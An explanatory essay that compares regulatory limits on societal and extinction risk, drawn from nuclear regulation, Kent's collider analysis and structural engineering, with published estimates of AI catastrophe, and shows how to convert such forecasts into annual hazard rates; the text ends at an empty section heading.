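Two activities could each give every person on Earth a one in a million chance of death per year. One kills people separately, about 8,000 a year. The other has a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, and otherwise kills nobody. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same for both, but most people would still regard the activities as very different.

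Regulators capture part of the difference by measuring societal risk as well as individual risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define societal risk as the probability of an event with many fatalities, and individual risk as one person's annual probability of death. They trace these ideas to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, comparable to the risks of everyday life. The passage they quote gives his lower target both as 10^-8 and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is 10^-7, so one of the two figures is off by a factor of ten.

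The physicist Adrian Kent extended limits of this kind to extinction. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined physicists' reassurances about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists had calculated from observations of supernovae that the probability of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. They added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years.

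That last claim confuses a cumulative probability with a rate. A period of 500 million years contains 50 million ten-year runs, so a danger exactly at the physicists' bound would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth during it. Kent pointed out the error, but his main objection was that even the ten-year figure was too high. His argument has five steps:

1. Multiply the probability by the number of people who would die. With six billion people alive at the time, a probability of 2 in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths.
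2. Treat that gamble as at least as bad as the certain loss of 120 lives. Kent bases this on two standard assumptions, that people are averse to risk, and that many deaths cost society at least as much as the same number of single deaths added together.
3. Find a limit that society already applies. Kent uses the UK's rules for disposing of solid nuclear waste, which he reads as forbidding a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people.
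4. Scale the limit to the whole population. Six billion is roughly a billion times five, so the permitted probability should be a billion times smaller, or 10^-15 per year. That is one in a thousand trillion.
5. Allow for aversion to large disasters, which makes 10^-15 too lenient. An acceptable probability would have to be well below it.

Kent then considers people who have not yet been born. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would prevent about 10^17 lives. Counting those lives as much as present ones would lower the limit by another factor of ten million, to 10^-22 per year. He acknowledges that this is controversial, partly because it is unclear who bears the loss when somebody never exists.

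The starting limit in the third step is open to question. Under the waste rules, operators had to keep the risk below 1 in 100,000 per year and were instructed to keep reducing it until it fell below one in a million. For the facility as a whole, the lower figure was closer to a target than a limit. It was also a separate limit on unlikely natural events, which supports Kent's use of it. The rules also protected individuals in the most exposed group, which could range from a few people to a few hundred. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 and a group of 300, the same calculation gives about one in two trillion per year. This is about 600 times more lenient than Kent's result but 200 million times stricter than ONR's level for individual risk.

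Nearly all of the difference between one in a million and 10^-15 comes from adding up deaths, so changing the starting limit won't satisfy anyone who finds Kent's conclusion too strict. On one view, a safety limit protects each person's claim not to be put in danger, and that claim is no stronger if others would die too. Someone who holds this view can use the individual limit, but anyone who thinks a regulator should also consider the number of deaths has to accept a stricter one, though not necessarily as strict as Kent's.

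ONR's figures fall between the two positions. Its level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is a tenth of its level for one person's risk of death, whereas exact proportion would make it a hundredth. The comparison is imperfect, because one person's risk of death differs from the frequency of accidents with one victim, but the figures don't clearly support exact proportion. They do show that ONR considers the number of deaths relevant.

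### Curves of frequency against deaths

A regulator can set one rule for accidents of every size by drawing a line on a chart. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people, and both scales increase tenfold at each step. An activity is acceptable if its accident frequencies lie below the line. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists charts of this kind for American dams and Dutch flood defences.

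The slope of the line sets how much rarer a larger accident must be. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which keeps the expected number of deaths per year constant. This is the proportional scaling in Kent's fourth step. With a slope of −2, the same accident must be a hundred times rarer, so the rule permits fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones. A regulator would use the steeper slope to express extra aversion to disasters.

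The table extends such lines from three starting points to eight billion deaths. The first two are ONR's targets for accidents with 100 or more deaths, and the third is Kent's reading of the waste rules, updated for today's population.

| Starting point | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths at 1 in 100,000 per year | 1.25 × 10^-13 per year | 1.6 × 10^-21 per year |
| 100 deaths at 1 in 10 million per year | 1.25 × 10^-15 per year | 1.6 × 10^-23 per year |
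| 5 deaths at 1 in a million per year | 6 × 10^-16 per year | 4 × 10^-25 per year |

With a slope of −1, ONR's objective gives almost the same result as Kent's argument, though it starts from a different rule. A slope of −2 lowers the ONR results by a factor of 80 million, and ONR's table doesn't specify which slope to use. ONR also meant its objective for nuclear accidents, and these lines extend far beyond any accident that a nuclear site could cause.

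Both cautious and alarming estimates of p(doom) exceed a limit this low. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction over a century is about one in a million per year, which is eight million times the most lenient value in the table. Anyone who accepts the extrapolation has in effect decided that every non-negligible chance of extinction is too high, and doesn't need to convert an estimate to check it against the limit.

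A limit stated for extinction itself, such as the one the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, would avoid the extrapolation. An early example came from Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bombs. He reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. This limit applied to a single decision rather than to a year. Compton doesn't seem to have derived it carefully, since Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the same project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up.

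Some people involved in the collider debate preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, about 10^-9 per year. Kent finds this unconvincing, because an unavoidable danger doesn't normally excuse an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. The danger from asteroids is also no longer unavoidable, since people could in principle deflect them.

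### The objection that limits reflect benefits

Society accepts some danger from nuclear plants because it wants electricity. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* states more generally that safety must be balanced against benefits that people would otherwise forgo. Koessler and colleagues list weighing harms against benefits among the choices that anyone setting an AI threshold must make. If advanced AI would bring much larger benefits than nuclear power, a limit borrowed from nuclear power might be too strict.

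A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so the average person's risk of death is about 0.75% per year. An AI that reduced this risk by one hundredth would lower each person's risk by about 7.5 in 100,000 per year. That would nearly offset an extinction risk at ONR's level of 1 in 10,000, if we consider only the chance that a given person dies.

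Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. Charles Jones treated the development of AI as a single gamble that leads to either faster growth or extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026) extend his approach in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two worlds. In one, people remain in charge, consumption grows at 1.75% a year, and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the other, AI takes over running the economy and consumption grows at 30% a year, but everyone dies immediately with probability p.

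If W₀ is the total welfare of the slow-growing world and W₁ that of the fast-growing one without a disaster, the gamble is worth W₁ × (1 − p). The highest risk the planner would accept is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁. This limit depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by θ (theta), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, based on studies of how individuals behave.

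They also calculate the highest continuing danger the planner would accept, in a version of the model where the hazard rate rises with consumption towards a ceiling. The results below use their baseline, in which the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

| Value of θ | Highest acceptable one-off risk | Highest acceptable ceiling on the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.65% per year |
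| 1.5 (preferred) | 0.28% | 0.0088% per year |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.000036% per year |

One passage of the paper gives the preferred one-off result as 0.0028%, but this is the proportion 0.0028 with a percent sign added, and the paper's table and discussion both support 0.28%. That figure also agrees with the yearly result of 0.0088%. Discounting at 3% gives the planner an effective horizon of about 33 years, and 0.0088% a year for 33 years comes to about 0.29%.

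Only the yearly results have the same unit as ONR's limits. The preferred result is about 1 in 11,000 per year, slightly stricter than ONR's level for individual risk and about 90 times more lenient than its objective. A calculation that gives full weight to the benefits of AI therefore produces a limit close to one that regulators set for nuclear power. But the planner would accept even the 1.05% a year implied by a 10% chance of extinction per decade if θ were 1, and would insist on a limit stricter than one in a million a year if θ were 2.

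The agreement with ONR probably owes something to chance, because the results are also sensitive to how rich people are at the start. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum that a person needs to survive, and the published results fit a starting value of about 47,000. This looks more like an annual income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. People that rich are already very close to the ceiling on welfare, so growth has little left to offer them. With a starting value of 100, the preferred one-off limit would rise from 0.28% to about 6%. (The 47,000 and the 6% are calculations from the model's equations and do not appear in the paper.)

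Jones also considered that AI might cure diseases and so reduce mortality, which makes the gamble more attractive. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could reduce other dangers but also increase them, for example by designing pathogens, and that the risk of extinction from natural causes is tiny compared with the risk from misaligned AI. This is a good answer to the claim that we need AI to save humanity from other catastrophes, but a weaker one to the calculation about ordinary deaths, most of which have nothing to do with extinction.

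One better reason to doubt that benefits justify a much higher limit concerns future generations. In the baseline model, the planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over, because discounting gives later losses almost no weight. British nuclear regulation does not treat future people this way. The 2026 draft of ONR's principles requires adequate protection for people "present and future", and the waste rules that Kent used gave future people at least as much protection as those alive now. Growiec and Prettner note that, without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so no finite period of rapid growth could compensate for losing it.

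The preferred value of θ may also be too low for a risk that everyone shares. It comes from the choices of individuals, who may accept some danger to themselves partly because their families and communities would survive them. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to dangers that strike everyone at once. They also observe that a few company heads and political leaders will probably make the actual decision, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it, and Khlaaf and Myers West criticise AI companies for doing both themselves.

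Someone who would accept a gamble may still want to reduce its risk. The planner with θ at 1 would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were no transformative AI. But the planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. British regulation makes the same distinction, because an operator in the middle band must keep reducing a tolerable risk as long as that is reasonably practicable.

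Kent answers the objection about benefits by returning to the 120 expected deaths. He believes no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, however valuable the physics, so that judgement already takes the benefits into account. He concedes that the benefits might justify a limit less strict than 10^-15, since basic research could lead to discoveries that save many lives. But such an argument can show only that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

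## Turning a probability over a fixed period into an annual rate

Converting a cumulative probability into an annual rate takes a little algebra and one assumption, that the danger is the same in every year. (All worked figures without a named source are illustrative arithmetic.)

### Deriving the conversion

Evan Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years leaves humanity a 90% chance of getting through the decade, which means getting through each of the ten years in turn. If a is the chance of catastrophe in any one year, the chance of surviving all ten is (1 − a)^10. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives 1 − a = 0.98952, so a is 1.048%, or about 1.05% a year. For a probability P over T years, the same steps give:

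annual probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The hazard rate h comes from the same reasoning with shorter steps. Divide a year into n equal pieces, each with a danger of h/n. The chance of surviving the year is (1 − h/n)^n, and as the pieces get shorter this approaches e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. The chance of surviving T years is then e^(−hT), so:

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

h = −ln(1 − P)/T

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of raising e to a power. The product hT is the cumulative hazard. For Hubinger's minimum it is 0.1054, so the hazard rate is 1.054% a year.

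The hazard rate is always higher than the annual probability, because once a catastrophe has happened, the danger in the rest of the year can't add to that probability. We can ignore the difference when the annual probability is 1% or less. If the danger varies from year to year, h is still the average hazard rate over the period, but the rate in a particular year may be very different.

The table converts Hubinger's minimum, the top of Geoffrey Hinton's earlier range, and the median from AI Impacts' 100-year question.

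| Estimate | Cumulative hazard | Hazard rate per year | Annual probability | Multiple of one in a million per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 10 years | 0.1054 | 1.054% | 1.048% | about 10,500 |
| 20% over 30 years | 0.2231 | 0.744% | 0.741% | about 7,400 |
| 5% over 100 years | 0.0513 | 0.051% | 0.051% | about 510 |

The last multiple is a maximum if the limit concerns deaths, since the AI Impacts question also covered disempowerment.

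### When simple division is good enough

Dividing P by T is quicker and gives nearly the same answer for small probabilities. Hubinger's 10% becomes 1% a year instead of 1.05%. The result is always too low because division doesn't account for the futures in which the catastrophe has already happened.

The size of the error in the hazard rate depends only on P. The length of the period makes no difference.

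| Cumulative probability | How far division falls below the hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 46% |
| 90% | 61% |

For probabilities up to about 20%, division gives a relative error of roughly half the probability. An error of 10% hardly matters when the estimate is thousands of times the limit, or when the forecaster's period is itself a guess. Division is good enough in those cases, and readers can check it in their heads.

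It fails for an estimate discussed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives a worked example with a 75% chance of catastrophe during a "takeoff" lasting 1.5 years. Takeoff begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan interprets the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

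A 75% probability over 1.5 years corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.25), or 1.386. Dividing that by 1.5 gives a hazard rate of 0.92 a year. The annual probability is 1 − 0.25^(1/1.5), or 60%. Dividing the 75% itself by 1.5 gives 50% a year, which is too low, because a 50% chance each year would produce only a 65% chance over 1.5 years.

A hazard rate of 0.92 a year does not mean a 92% chance of catastrophe within a year. Unlike a probability, a hazard rate can exceed 1. If the same 75% applied to six months, the hazard rate would be 2.77 a year and the annual probability 94%, while dividing 75% by half a year would give an impossible 150%. At rates this high, anyone publishing a converted figure needs to specify whether it is a hazard rate or an annual probability. The annual probability is the one to compare with a limit stated as a chance per year.

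### Turning an annual limit into a budget

The conversion also works in reverse. If an activity's annual risk stays exactly at a limit a for T years, its cumulative probability is 1 − (1 − a)^T. This is the most risk that the limit would allow over the whole period.

| Annual limit | Budget for a decade | Budget for a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (ONR's objective for one person's risk) | 0.001% | 0.01% |
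| 1 in 100,000 (ONR's level for accidents with 100 or more deaths) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (ONR's level for one person's risk) | 0.1% | 1% |

Multiplying the limit by the number of years is accurate enough for budgets this small, but not for larger ones. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of about 11%. Over ten years the same hazard adds up to 1.2, which would be 120% if read as a probability, whereas the formula gives 70%.

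A budget, meaning the total probability that a limit allows over a period, is often easier to explain than an annual rate. A limit of one in a million per year allows at most 0.001% over a decade, which readers can compare directly with a forecast of "10% within the next decade". The forecast stays in the form they already know and the forecaster chose. The ratio is 10,000 instead of 10,500 because this comparison ignores a small effect: a constant annual rate adds slightly less to the total each year, as the chance of having survived until then falls.

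Using the budget also requires less guesswork than converting the forecast into an annual rate. A regulator's limit is the same every year, so compounding it is exact, while the forecast risk may fall mostly in a few years. If the risk stayed within the limit every year, the total could not exceed the budget. A forecast above the budget therefore implies that the limit is exceeded in at least one year, however unevenly the risk is spread.

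A forecast below the budget is less conclusive, because the risk may be concentrated in a few years. Suppose a forecast gives a 0.5% chance of extinction over a century, which is half of what ONR's level of 1 in 10,000 per year would allow over that period. If all of that risk fell within one decade, the annual rate in that decade would be about five times ONR's level.

Converting estimates into rates is still better for comparing forecasts that cover different periods, because each period would otherwise need its own budget. For example, a table of ten estimates with six different end dates is much easier to read as rates.

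### A precedent from structural engineering

Structural engineers already state a single target over two periods. The British edition of the European standard EN 1990, *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), recommends minimum values of a reliability index, β, for parts of a building such as beams and columns. If a beam can bear a load R and has to carry a load E, it fails when the margin R − E is zero or less. β is the average margin divided by its standard deviation. If the margin is normally distributed, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

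For ordinary homes and offices, the standard recommends a β of at least 4.7 for a reference period of one year and 3.8 for 50 years. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 1.3 in a million and 7.2 in 100,000. Without the periods, the second target would look 55 times more lenient, although both describe the reliability of the same beam over different lengths of time.

The formula Φ(β_n) = Φ(β_1)^n links them, where β_1 applies to one year and β_n to n years. Φ(β) is the probability that the beam survives, so this is the rule already used for Hubinger's estimate, that surviving n years means surviving one year n times. The table applies the formula to all three of the standard's reliability classes.

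| Type of building | Target for 1 year | Target for 50 years | 50-year figure calculated from the 1-year target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouses, farm storage | 1.3 in 100,000 | 4.8 in 10,000 | 6.7 in 10,000 |
| Homes, offices | 1.3 in a million | 7.2 in 100,000 | 6.5 in 100,000 |
| Concert halls, grandstands | 1 in 10 million | 8.5 in a million | 5 in a million |

The last two columns differ mainly because the standard rounds β to one decimal place, and changing β by 0.1 changes the probability by a factor of about 1.5. In the concert-hall row, the difference is slightly larger than rounding can explain.

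*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives the reliability target for American bridges as a failure probability of about 2.3 in 10,000 over a 75-year service life. Dividing by 75 gives about 3.1 in a million per year, and simple division is accurate here because the probability is so small.

EN 1990 limits its formula to structures where the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maxima are statistically independent. Wind is an example, if the strength of one year's worst storm is unrelated to that of the next. A beam's strength is not independent from year to year, because a beam made with bad concrete is weak in all 50 years. A beam that has survived 20 winters is probably among the stronger ones, so its chance of failing in the next 30 years is lower than the formula gives.

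Much of the uncertainty about AI concerns facts that are fixed but unknown, rather than risks that recur independently each year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that nobody can control superhuman AI, in which case it kills everyone within ten years, and a 90% chance that the problem is soluble and everyone is safe. The forecaster's estimate of the risk is then 10% over a decade and still 10% over a century. Treating the decades as independent, each with a 10% risk, would give about 65% over a century, which the forecaster doesn't believe.

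The average rate of 1.05% a year is still correct for the first decade, but the forecaster's answer doesn't support extending it beyond that decade. Likewise, a ten-year estimate such as Hubinger's is not enough by itself to calculate the risk "this century".

EN 1990 is a precedent for the arithmetic, but its numbers would make a poor limit for AI. They apply to structural members, not whole buildings, and the standard describes its failure probabilities as notional values for comparing designs. The calculations also leave out human error, which significantly affects how often real structures fail. A p(doom) normally includes human error, which many forecasters consider a large part of the danger. The figures come from the first generation of the Eurocodes. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) describes a second generation, so anyone quoting a target should name the edition.

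### Forecasts with several dates

A forecaster who gives probabilities for two dates has supplied information about when the danger falls. Let P1 be the probability by year T1 and P2 the probability by a later year, T2. To reach T2 safely, humanity has to reach T1 and then survive the interval between them, so 1 − P2 = (1 − P1) × e^(−h(T2 − T1)). Rearranging gives the hazard rate within the interval:

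h = ln((1 − P1)/(1 − P2))/(T2 − T1)

If the result is negative, the forecaster has given the later date a lower probability than the earlier one, and the two probabilities can't both be right if they refer to the same event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives median forecasts for an AI catastrophe of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% for the same years if it is slow. The rates below assume that each forecast period starts in mid-2026 and runs to the end of the year named.

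| Interval | Rapid progress | Slow progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.22% per year | 0.018% per year | 13 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.21% per year | 0.046% per year | 4.5 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.11% per year | 0.020% per year | 5.3 |
| Whole period | 0.14% per year | 0.027% per year | 5.2 |

With rapid progress, the annual risk is about the same before 2031 as from 2031 to 2050, and then it halves. With slow progress, it peaks between 2031 and 2050. A single rate for the whole period would hide both patterns and understate the near-term risk under rapid progress by more than a third.

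The first row is the least certain. If "by 2030" meant the start of that year, the period would be a year shorter and the rapid-progress rate would rise to 0.29%. The median answers for 2050 and 2100 may also come from different experts, so the rates reflect the panel's published answers and may not match any one member's view.

The choice of scenario matters more than either problem when we compare the rates with ONR's limits. The catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity, so the average person's annual risk of dying in it is at least a tenth of each rate. With rapid progress, that minimum is between 1.1 and 2.2 in 10,000 per year, which is above ONR's level of 1 in 10,000 in every interval. With slow progress, it is between 1.8 and 4.6 in 100,000 per year, which is below the level but well above the objective of one in a million. We can't conclude that the slow scenario meets the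 level, though, because the catastrophe might kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the same method in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), a study of whether faster science is worth the dangers it brings. He applied it to the 2022 forecasting tournament's questions about genetically engineered pandemics. The median biosecurity expert put the chance of such a pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Clancy calculated annual rates of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% after that.

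The cumulative probabilities rise throughout, but the annual rate falls after 2050 to a seventh of its peak. Clancy treats the changes in rate as weak evidence, partly because the tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts. His first interval seems a year too short. He counts seven years from 2023 to 2030, but the question ran to the end of 2030, so the interval is eight years and the first rate falls to about 0.15%.

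### Clancy's conversion of Ord's estimate

Clancy also converted Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from causes other than AI, in *The Precipice*, into an annual rate. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe at one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten. Clancy subtracted the second from the first to get one in 15, treated this as the chance of extinction from other causes by 2100, and arrived at 0.08% a year.

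He doesn't give the number of years, but 0.08% is consistent with dividing the probability by the 80 years from 2020 to 2100. Compounding over that period would give 0.09%. Ord himself used a period of a hundred years, which lowers the annual rate to 0.07%.

The subtraction also assumes that Ord's one in ten is the chance that AI causes the catastrophe before anything else does. If it is instead the chance of catastrophe from AI alone, and AI and the other causes are independent, the risk from the other causes alone is 1 − (5/6)/(9/10), or 7.4%, rather than 6.7%. Clancy used this method elsewhere in the study to separate biological from other causes of extinction.

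Clancy estimated a yearly chance of about 2% that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a useful guide. Transformative AI contributes 1.6 percentage points of that and a major economic break another 0.3, so moving the extinction rate from 0.08% to 0.07% or 0.09% would barely change his result. He also converted the 1.6% annual rate back into a 27.5% chance of transformative AI by 2043, which readers can compare with other forecasts.

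The 0.08% is not Ord's annual risk from AI, because it covers all of his causes except AI, which Clancy removed. Over Ord's full hundred years, his estimate for AI converts to the 0.11% a year given earlier, and his one in six for all causes converts to 0.18% a year.

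## Estimates that depend on advanced AI arriving, and risk that is uneven over time

A constant hazard rate describes a danger that starts now and stays the same every year. Some estimates of AI catastrophe don't start now. Paul Christiano's 20% chance that most humans die covers the ten years after AI becomes able to make human labour obsolete. If that happens in 2040, his ten years end in 2050, and the 20% tells us nothing about the years before 2040. Anyone who reads it as 20% per decade from today is assuming that the AI already exists. (Worked figures without a named source are again illustrative arithmetic.)

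### Weighting the risk by the date of arrival

To convert such an estimate into a probability for the next ten years, take each year in which the AI might arrive. Multiply the chance that it arrives in that year by the chance of catastrophe in the part of the decade that remains, then add up the ten products:

P = p₁R(9.5) + p₂R(8.5) + … + p₁₀R(0.5)

Here p₁ is the chance that the AI arrives in the first year, p₂ the chance that it arrives in the second, and so on. R(s) is the chance of catastrophe within s years of arrival. The half years come from assuming that the AI arrives in the middle of a year.

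Suppose that the AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already, and that the 20% risk is spread evenly over the ten years after it arrives, at 2 percentage points a year.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Risk in the rest of the decade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 19% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 4.75% | 17% | 0.81% |
| 3 | 4.51% | 15% | 0.68% |
| 4 | 4.29% | 13% | 0.56% |
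| 5 | 4.07% | 11% | 0.45% |
| 6 | 3.87% | 9% | 0.35% |
| 7 | 3.68% | 7% | 0.26% |
| 8 | 3.49% | 5% | 0.17% |
| 9 | 3.32% | 3% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 3.15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Total | 40% | | about 4.4% |

The chance of catastrophe in the next decade is therefore about 4.4%, less than a quarter of the original 20%. Multiplying 20% by the 40% chance of arrival would give 8%, which is the total risk from AI built within the decade, including the nearly half that falls after the decade ends.

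The 4.4% chance of catastrophe over ten years averages about 0.44% a year, but no single rate describes the decade well because the yearly chance rises from 0.05% in the first year, when the AI probably doesn't exist yet, to 0.77% in the tenth. The second decade adds another 6.3 percentage points, more than the first.

The answer also depends heavily on the 5% arrival rate, so the table below repeats the calculation with three others. The lowest comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

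A faster one uses Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan outlines in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, then pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts. The 2035 date suggests when the plan's designers think AI could reach that level, though it is not a forecast. In the table, advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035.

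The fastest arrival rate follows from Marcus Williams's reported 70% risk of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. AI can't cause extinction until somebody builds an AI capable of it, so his estimate implies at least a 70% chance that such an AI arrives within three years under the same condition, or about 33% a year.

| Basis for the arrival rate | Chance of arrival per year | Arrival within ten years | Catastrophe within ten years | Average hazard rate |
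|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance by 2047 | 3.2% | 28% | 3.0% | 0.30% per year |
| Worked example | 5% | 40% | 4.4% | 0.44% per year |
| Even chance by 2035 | 7.4% | 54% | 6.0% | 0.62% per year |
| Williams's implied minimum | 33% | 98% | 15% | 1.6% per year |

The fivefold difference in results matters a good deal to anyone planning for the next ten years, but less for a comparison with nuclear limits. If most humans die, the average person's risk is at least half the hazard rate, so even the top row implies a risk of about 0.15% a year, 15 times ONR's level of 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance of arrival would have to be only about 0.2% to bring the risk down to that level.

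The arrival forecast used to convert a risk estimate should refer to the same kind of AI as the estimate, but the forecasts and estimates here match only roughly. AI that outperforms top experts at desk work might arrive years before AI that makes all human labour obsolete.

The risk over the next decade also depends on how soon the danger follows AI's arrival. Fortune (2023) quotes another of Christiano's estimates, a chance of doom of up to 50-50 "shortly after" AI reaches human level. If the yearly chance of arrival is 5% and the 50% risk is spread over the ten years after arrival, the risk of doom over the next decade is 11%. If "shortly after" means within a year, it is 19%. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* quotes the condition that AI first reaches human level in the article, but the headline gives 50% without it.

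Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more exact about timing. In a 2011 answer that If Anyone Builds It reproduces, he gave a probability of human extinction in the year after "something like human level AI". His probability was vague: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". On the same assumptions, that range converts to 2% to 19% over the next decade.

The calculation so far uses the same risk for every arrival date. A forecaster might reasonably think that early arrival is more dangerous, because it leaves less time for safety research. If the risk is 30% for AI that arrives in the first five years and 10% for AI that arrives later, the worked example gives 5.6% instead of 4.4%.

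### Estimates that already include the chance of arrival

The opposite error is to multiply by the chance that advanced AI arrives when the forecaster has already allowed for it. Victoria Krakovna put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at 20%. The question set a date but no conditions, so her estimate already covers futures in which nobody builds dangerous AI and needs no further discount.

Evan Hubinger's minimum of 10% within the next decade also already includes the possibility that advanced AI does not arrive. Multiplying it by a 40% chance of arrival, to get 4%, would count that possibility twice. If Hubinger agreed with the 40%, dividing his 10% by it would give his conditional estimate, which is at least a 25% chance that AI arriving within the decade would kill everyone before the decade ends.

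The wording usually shows whether an estimate is conditional on advanced AI arriving. It is conditional if its period begins with an event, as in "within ten years of building powerful AI", or if the forecaster has added an "if". Otherwise, an estimate for a period that begins today is usually unconditional.

If a group estimates risk both with and without assuming that advanced AI arrives, the two estimates also indicate how likely the group thinks arrival is. The 2022 superforecasters' extinction forecast more than quadrupled when they assumed that human-level or transformative AI arrives by 2070. If the group's medians behaved like one person's beliefs, they would imply a chance below 25% that such AI arrives by then. The superforecasters' optimism about extinction therefore partly reflected doubt that such AI would arrive by 2070.

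### State hazard and step hazard

Risk can be uneven over time even when advanced AI is certain to arrive. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between existential "state risks" and "step risks". A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable situation, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from a transition, such as creating the first superintelligence. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) notes that Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk". The corresponding rates are state hazard, which is the risk per month or year, and step hazard, which is the risk per advance in capability.

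*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats superintelligence as a step risk. Total risk rises sharply when it arrives and then probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence can prevent later ones. If this is right, a rate averaged over a century overstates the risk in nearly every year and greatly understates it in the few years around superintelligence's arrival.

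Delay leaves people exposed for longer to state risks, including those from other technologies. Bostrom thought these risks were low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, this was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how the speed of technological progress affects each kind of risk. In its model of transition risk, the hazard rate is proportional to that speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on any stretch of progress, so the total hazard over that stretch changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

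| Value of ζ | Kind of danger | Hazard rate at double speed | Total danger at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | State hazard only | Unchanged | Halved |
| 1 | Step hazard, the same at any speed | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 2 | Step hazard made worse by haste | Quadrupled | Doubled |

When ζ is 1, progress is like Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger twice in a minute is no more dangerous than pulling it twice in an hour. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take this comparison from the economist Charles Jones.

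Unlike slowing down, stopping technological growth altogether removes all future step hazard. Any state hazard continues, however, and a constant state hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that total risk is typically lowest at a rate of technological growth above zero.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, treats this as a strong case against slowing down. But it also quotes the paper's exception, that faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

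The case for speeding up is also weaker for AI alone than for technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest result assumes that everything that affects the hazard, including safety measures, speeds up together. In one of their examples, the dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. So their results don't settle whether slowing AI alone would make people safer.

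### A scenario with most of the danger at the end

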